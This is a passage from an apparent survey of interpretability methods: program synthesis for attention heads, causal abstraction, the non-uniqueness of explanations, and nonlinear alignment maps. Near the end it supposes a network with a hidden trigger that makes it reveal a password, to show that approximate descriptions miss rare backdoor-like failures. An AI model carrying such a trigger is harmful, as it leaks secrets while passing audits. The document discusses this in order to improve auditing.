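Researchers have mostly found circuits in these models, which are not programs. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) describe how researchers first find the smallest part of the network that produces a behaviour, and then work out what algorithm that part carries out. In a well-known example, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". The circuit shows which attention heads are needed for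 sentences of this form, but not what they do in other text. Sun and Toneva warn that a search for the circuit that predicts text in general might return the entire model.

In the copying task, the token that comes next could be anywhere in the list, so a circuit would need a connection to every position, and a longer list would need a larger circuit. The program replaces these connections with one line that works at any length the model accepts. A program also leaves out where in the network the computation happens. When Huang and colleagues trained ten networks to find the most frequent token, pruning left seven different circuits, but all ten networks gave the same program.

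Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) have probably gone furthest in describing language models with programs, in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They gave a language model examples of where an attention head attends in short stories, and prompted it to write a Python function that predicts this from the text alone. Doing this for all 1,664 heads in four models, including GPT-2 and a three-billion-parameter Llama, cost about $150.

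The researchers score each program by how much its attention weights overlap with the head's. If the head gives two tokens half its attention each and the program gives all of its attention to one of them, the overlap is 0.5 and the combined weight is 1.5, so the score is 1/3. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, programs averaged only 0.28 on the heads they were written for. Choosing the best program for each head from the whole collection raised the average to 0.67, which suggests that many heads do similar, simple things. In GPT-2, for example, a large share of heads mostly attend to the first token.

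Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the models with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing 30% to 40% of the heads did not noticeably reduce accuracy on six question-answering tests, which they take to mean that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But deleting the same heads had nearly the same effect on the tests until about half of the heads were gone in GPT-2, and about a third in TinyLlama. For these two models, the tests therefore show mainly that the heads did not matter much. How well the models predict text is better evidence, because the programs did better than deletion on that measure at every level in GPT-2 and Llama.

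These programs also describe only which tokens an attention head attends to. The MLPs and the weights that determine what information the head passes on all stay the same. Some programs may not be fully readable, since they can call spaCy, a software library whose grammar parser is usually a trained neural network.

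## Is a recovered description the right one, and the only one?

A program can give the same outputs as a network and still describe a different computation. To add 1, 2 and 3, we can start with 1 + 2 or with 2 + 3. Both methods give 6, so no test of inputs and outputs can show which one a network uses. Researchers therefore change values inside the network and check whether the output responds as the program predicts. The theory behind these tests is called causal abstraction.

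### Swapping values between inputs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three whole numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the sum at some location, then adds the third. To test this, we run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), copy the activations at that location from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers, 9 replaces 3 there and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. This swap is called an interchange intervention. The hypothesis has to predict the resulting output for every pair of inputs.

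Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general definition. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for calculating each one from the others. An alignment gives each variable in the algorithm its own group of units in the network, and a rule for translating the group's activations into a value of the variable. Some units may belong to no group. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if

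τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Here τ translates states and ω translates interventions. The separate groups matter because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not by itself say where the network represents each variable. In practice, researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

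These tests can settle questions that observing ordinary behaviour cannot. In the XOR network, with inputs of 0 or 1, the first hidden unit is positive when at least one input is 1 ("or"), and the second when both are ("and"). The output unit might compute "or is true and and is false", or it might compute "exactly one of or and and is true". These descriptions agree on all four inputs, because "and" is never true when "or" is false. We can create that case with a swap, by copying the second unit's value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0). The output is then 0 − 2 × 1 = −2. If outputs above 0.5 count as 1 and the rest as 0, the network's answer is 0. The first description predicts 0 and the second predicts 1, so the second is wrong.

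### Many explanations of one small network

An explanation can pass such tests without being unique. It is identifiable if the evidence rules out all incompatible alternatives. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checks whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to search exhaustively, including an MLP with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR.

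They first looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network and checking whether the rest still computed XOR perfectly, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its units as logic gates so that every gate followed correctly from the ones before it. This gave 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of units that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

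As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit-based explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match.

Some of these conflicts are mild. Suppose a network contains two copies of the XOR network and adds their outputs. Either copy still works if we delete the other, so each copy is a perfect circuit, and so is the pair. All three use the same algorithm, but Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible even when they differ only in location. The deletion test shows only that a circuit can do the task alone, not that the full network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out, which might eliminate many of the circuits. But the 159 matches scored perfectly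 on a causal test and still included two different algorithms.

Larger networks might have fewer competing explanations if they have less spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as they added gates, up to four. But a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone, and nobody can search a language model exhaustively to count its circuits.

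### When the map does the work

A feature in a large network is usually spread over many units, so swapping a few units would not isolate it. Researchers instead train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates and convert the result back. They usually use a rotation as the map because they assume that networks represent features as directions.

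Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
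- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Most large networks probably come close to meeting the first four conditions. The result holds because each input puts the network in a distinct state, so the map can work like a lookup table. The map can be built so that converting back after any swap gives a state that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the chosen state into an output.

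The experiments also included networks that could not do the task, which the theorem does not cover. Language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, had to supply the missing name in sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models with random weights. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that a network uses the algorithm unless the map is restricted.

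### Narrower maps and harder tests

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's ability at the task. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the features are linear. But evidence is growing that networks encode some features nonlinearly, and nobody has a principled rule for how much flexibility to allow.

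Linear maps can mislead too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a language model with an extra unit that is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. The unit has no outgoing weights, so it affects nothing. The model writes "are" if another direction, n, is positive and "is" if n is negative. Suppose n is −0.5 for both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter". Now take a new coordinate halfway between the gender unit and n, and copy its value from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence. This raises both the gender unit and n by 1, so n becomes 0.5 and the model writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender unit.

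A simple check would show that the description in this example is false, because the unaltered model still writes "is" after "the woman next to the counter". The check would not help if the false description gave the same ordinary outputs as the network. Sutter and colleagues report finding such parasite features in pretrained models tested on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

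Another reply is that a description must generalise. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that under unrestricted maps, a network does in a minimal sense implement all those algorithms, but argues that not every such implementation explains anything. If a child who can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces is using a general idea of sameness, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A good description of a network should likewise predict what the network does with new kinds of input. The paper cites an experiment in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

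The lookup-table maps fail this test. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. It had done well on new sentences that used names from its training data, so the result depends heavily on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

The last reply is that several explanations can be acceptable if each serves its purpose. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. This example is reassuring only for explanations known to agree in every case. Two explanations of a language model may agree on every input tested so far but differ on others.

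### Comparing networks without naming their algorithms

Sun and Toneva test whether two networks work in the same way without first describing how either one works. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They check whether a network's internal activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer and 1 if the variant and the other network are equally likely to be closer.

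They tested this on transformers built to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Six programs, four based on sorting and two on counting, each had 100 implementations. Scores were high between networks that shared a program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. Earlier circuit research had also found that the two families solve this task differently.

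If the method is reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion. But they have to choose a circuit before they can make the variants, and Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in a network with six hidden units. A different choice of circuit might give a different score.

### Same function, different geometry

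Weights may contain evidence about an algorithm that behaviour does not. Murfet and Troiani show this for Turing machines, idealised computers whose programs are finite tables of instructions. They let each table entry be misread with some probability. Ordinary programs then become points in a continuous space, much like settings of a network's weights, and each point has a loss.

Suppose one program stores a crucial bit once, and another stores it three times and takes a majority vote. Without errors, they compute the same function. If each copy is misread 1% of the time, the first program gets the bit wrong 1% of the time and the second only about 0.03%, because at least two copies have to be misread. The two programs therefore differ in local geometry, with the loss rising much more slowly around the second.

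Murfet and Troiani make this exact by counting, for each entry i and input x, the single misreadings that make the output wrong. If this count is gᵢ(x) and wᵢ measures the error in entry i, a polynomial with the same geometry as the loss begins

H(w) ≈ average over x of (Σᵢ gᵢ(x)wᵢ)²

near the program. If two entries always matter for the same inputs and to the same degree, the formula depends only on the sum of their errors. If no single misreading matters, as with the majority vote, these terms vanish altogether. Such error correction gives an upper bound on the learning coefficient, so a Bayesian learner can prefer one program to another that makes identical predictions.

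This is consistent with the findings of Méloux and colleagues, whose tests did not use the geometry of the loss. That geometry might distinguish some of the explanations their tests did not rule out. So far, the support consists of theorems and worked examples for Turing machines. Murfet and Troiani note that they cannot check their claim against a general formal definition of a program's internal structure, because none exists. A difference in geometry also shows only that two implementations differ, and does not give a readable account of either.

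### How accurate does a description have to be?

Descriptions of real networks are usually approximate. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an algorithm that predicts the results of 70% of interchange interventions is mostly right or completely misleading. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In the early layers, the three numbers could be swapped separately, but by layer 11 only their total could be swapped. In the layers between, no informative description was fully accurate, and the most accurate description based on a partial sum used the sum of the first two numbers.

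A D-RASP program could meet the 90% criterion and still miss rare failures. Suppose a network receives a million requests, and 100 of them contain a trigger that makes it reveal a password. A program that matches 90% of the network's outputs is wrong on 100,000 requests, which could include all 100 with the trigger. Even a program that matches 99.99% is wrong on 100 requests, and those could be exactly the ones with the trigger. The description "it never reveals the password" is that accurate, but it is useless to an auditor because it misses every leak.

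Geiger and colleagues allow the error of an approximate abstraction to be averaged over interventions, but also mention using the largest discrepancy instead. The largest discrepancy matters for a rare failure, but finding or bounding it means accounting for the whole input set, which raises the same difficulties as exact verification and sound bounds.

Pîslar and colleagues instead allow a description to cover only some inputs. They assign each input either to an algorithm that predicts the results of the swaps well or to a trivial model that describes none of the internal steps. On a small logic task, single algorithms explained at most about half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while one combination explained 88%. An auditor could then concentrate on the remaining 12%. However, the method compares every input with every other, which was possible only because the tasks had 64 and 1,000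 inputs.

### Full reverse engineering or partial tools

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete account. Olah takes the ambitious view, comparing the work to reverse engineering a binary. Geiger and colleagues also defended a high standard in 2021, in reply to doubts raised by Lillicrap and Kording. Geiger's group trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that it realised the causal structure of a logical algorithm for the task, but only partially. The result therefore gives the ambitious view qualified support.

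On the pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help someone predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues trace this standard to philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen and describe a dispute where it mattered. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that swapping coordinates can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a network works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the resulting explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network.

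Non-uniqueness is a more serious problem for the ambitious aim of a complete account, which is supposed to identify the algorithm the network really uses. Someone who only wants to change a particular behaviour can make the change and test it, even if other explanations would have worked equally well. But the test covers only some inputs, so it gives little assurance about a trigger that nobody has tried. Ruling out such a trigger requires an account that covers the whole network, or at least one that identifies the parts it leaves unexplained.
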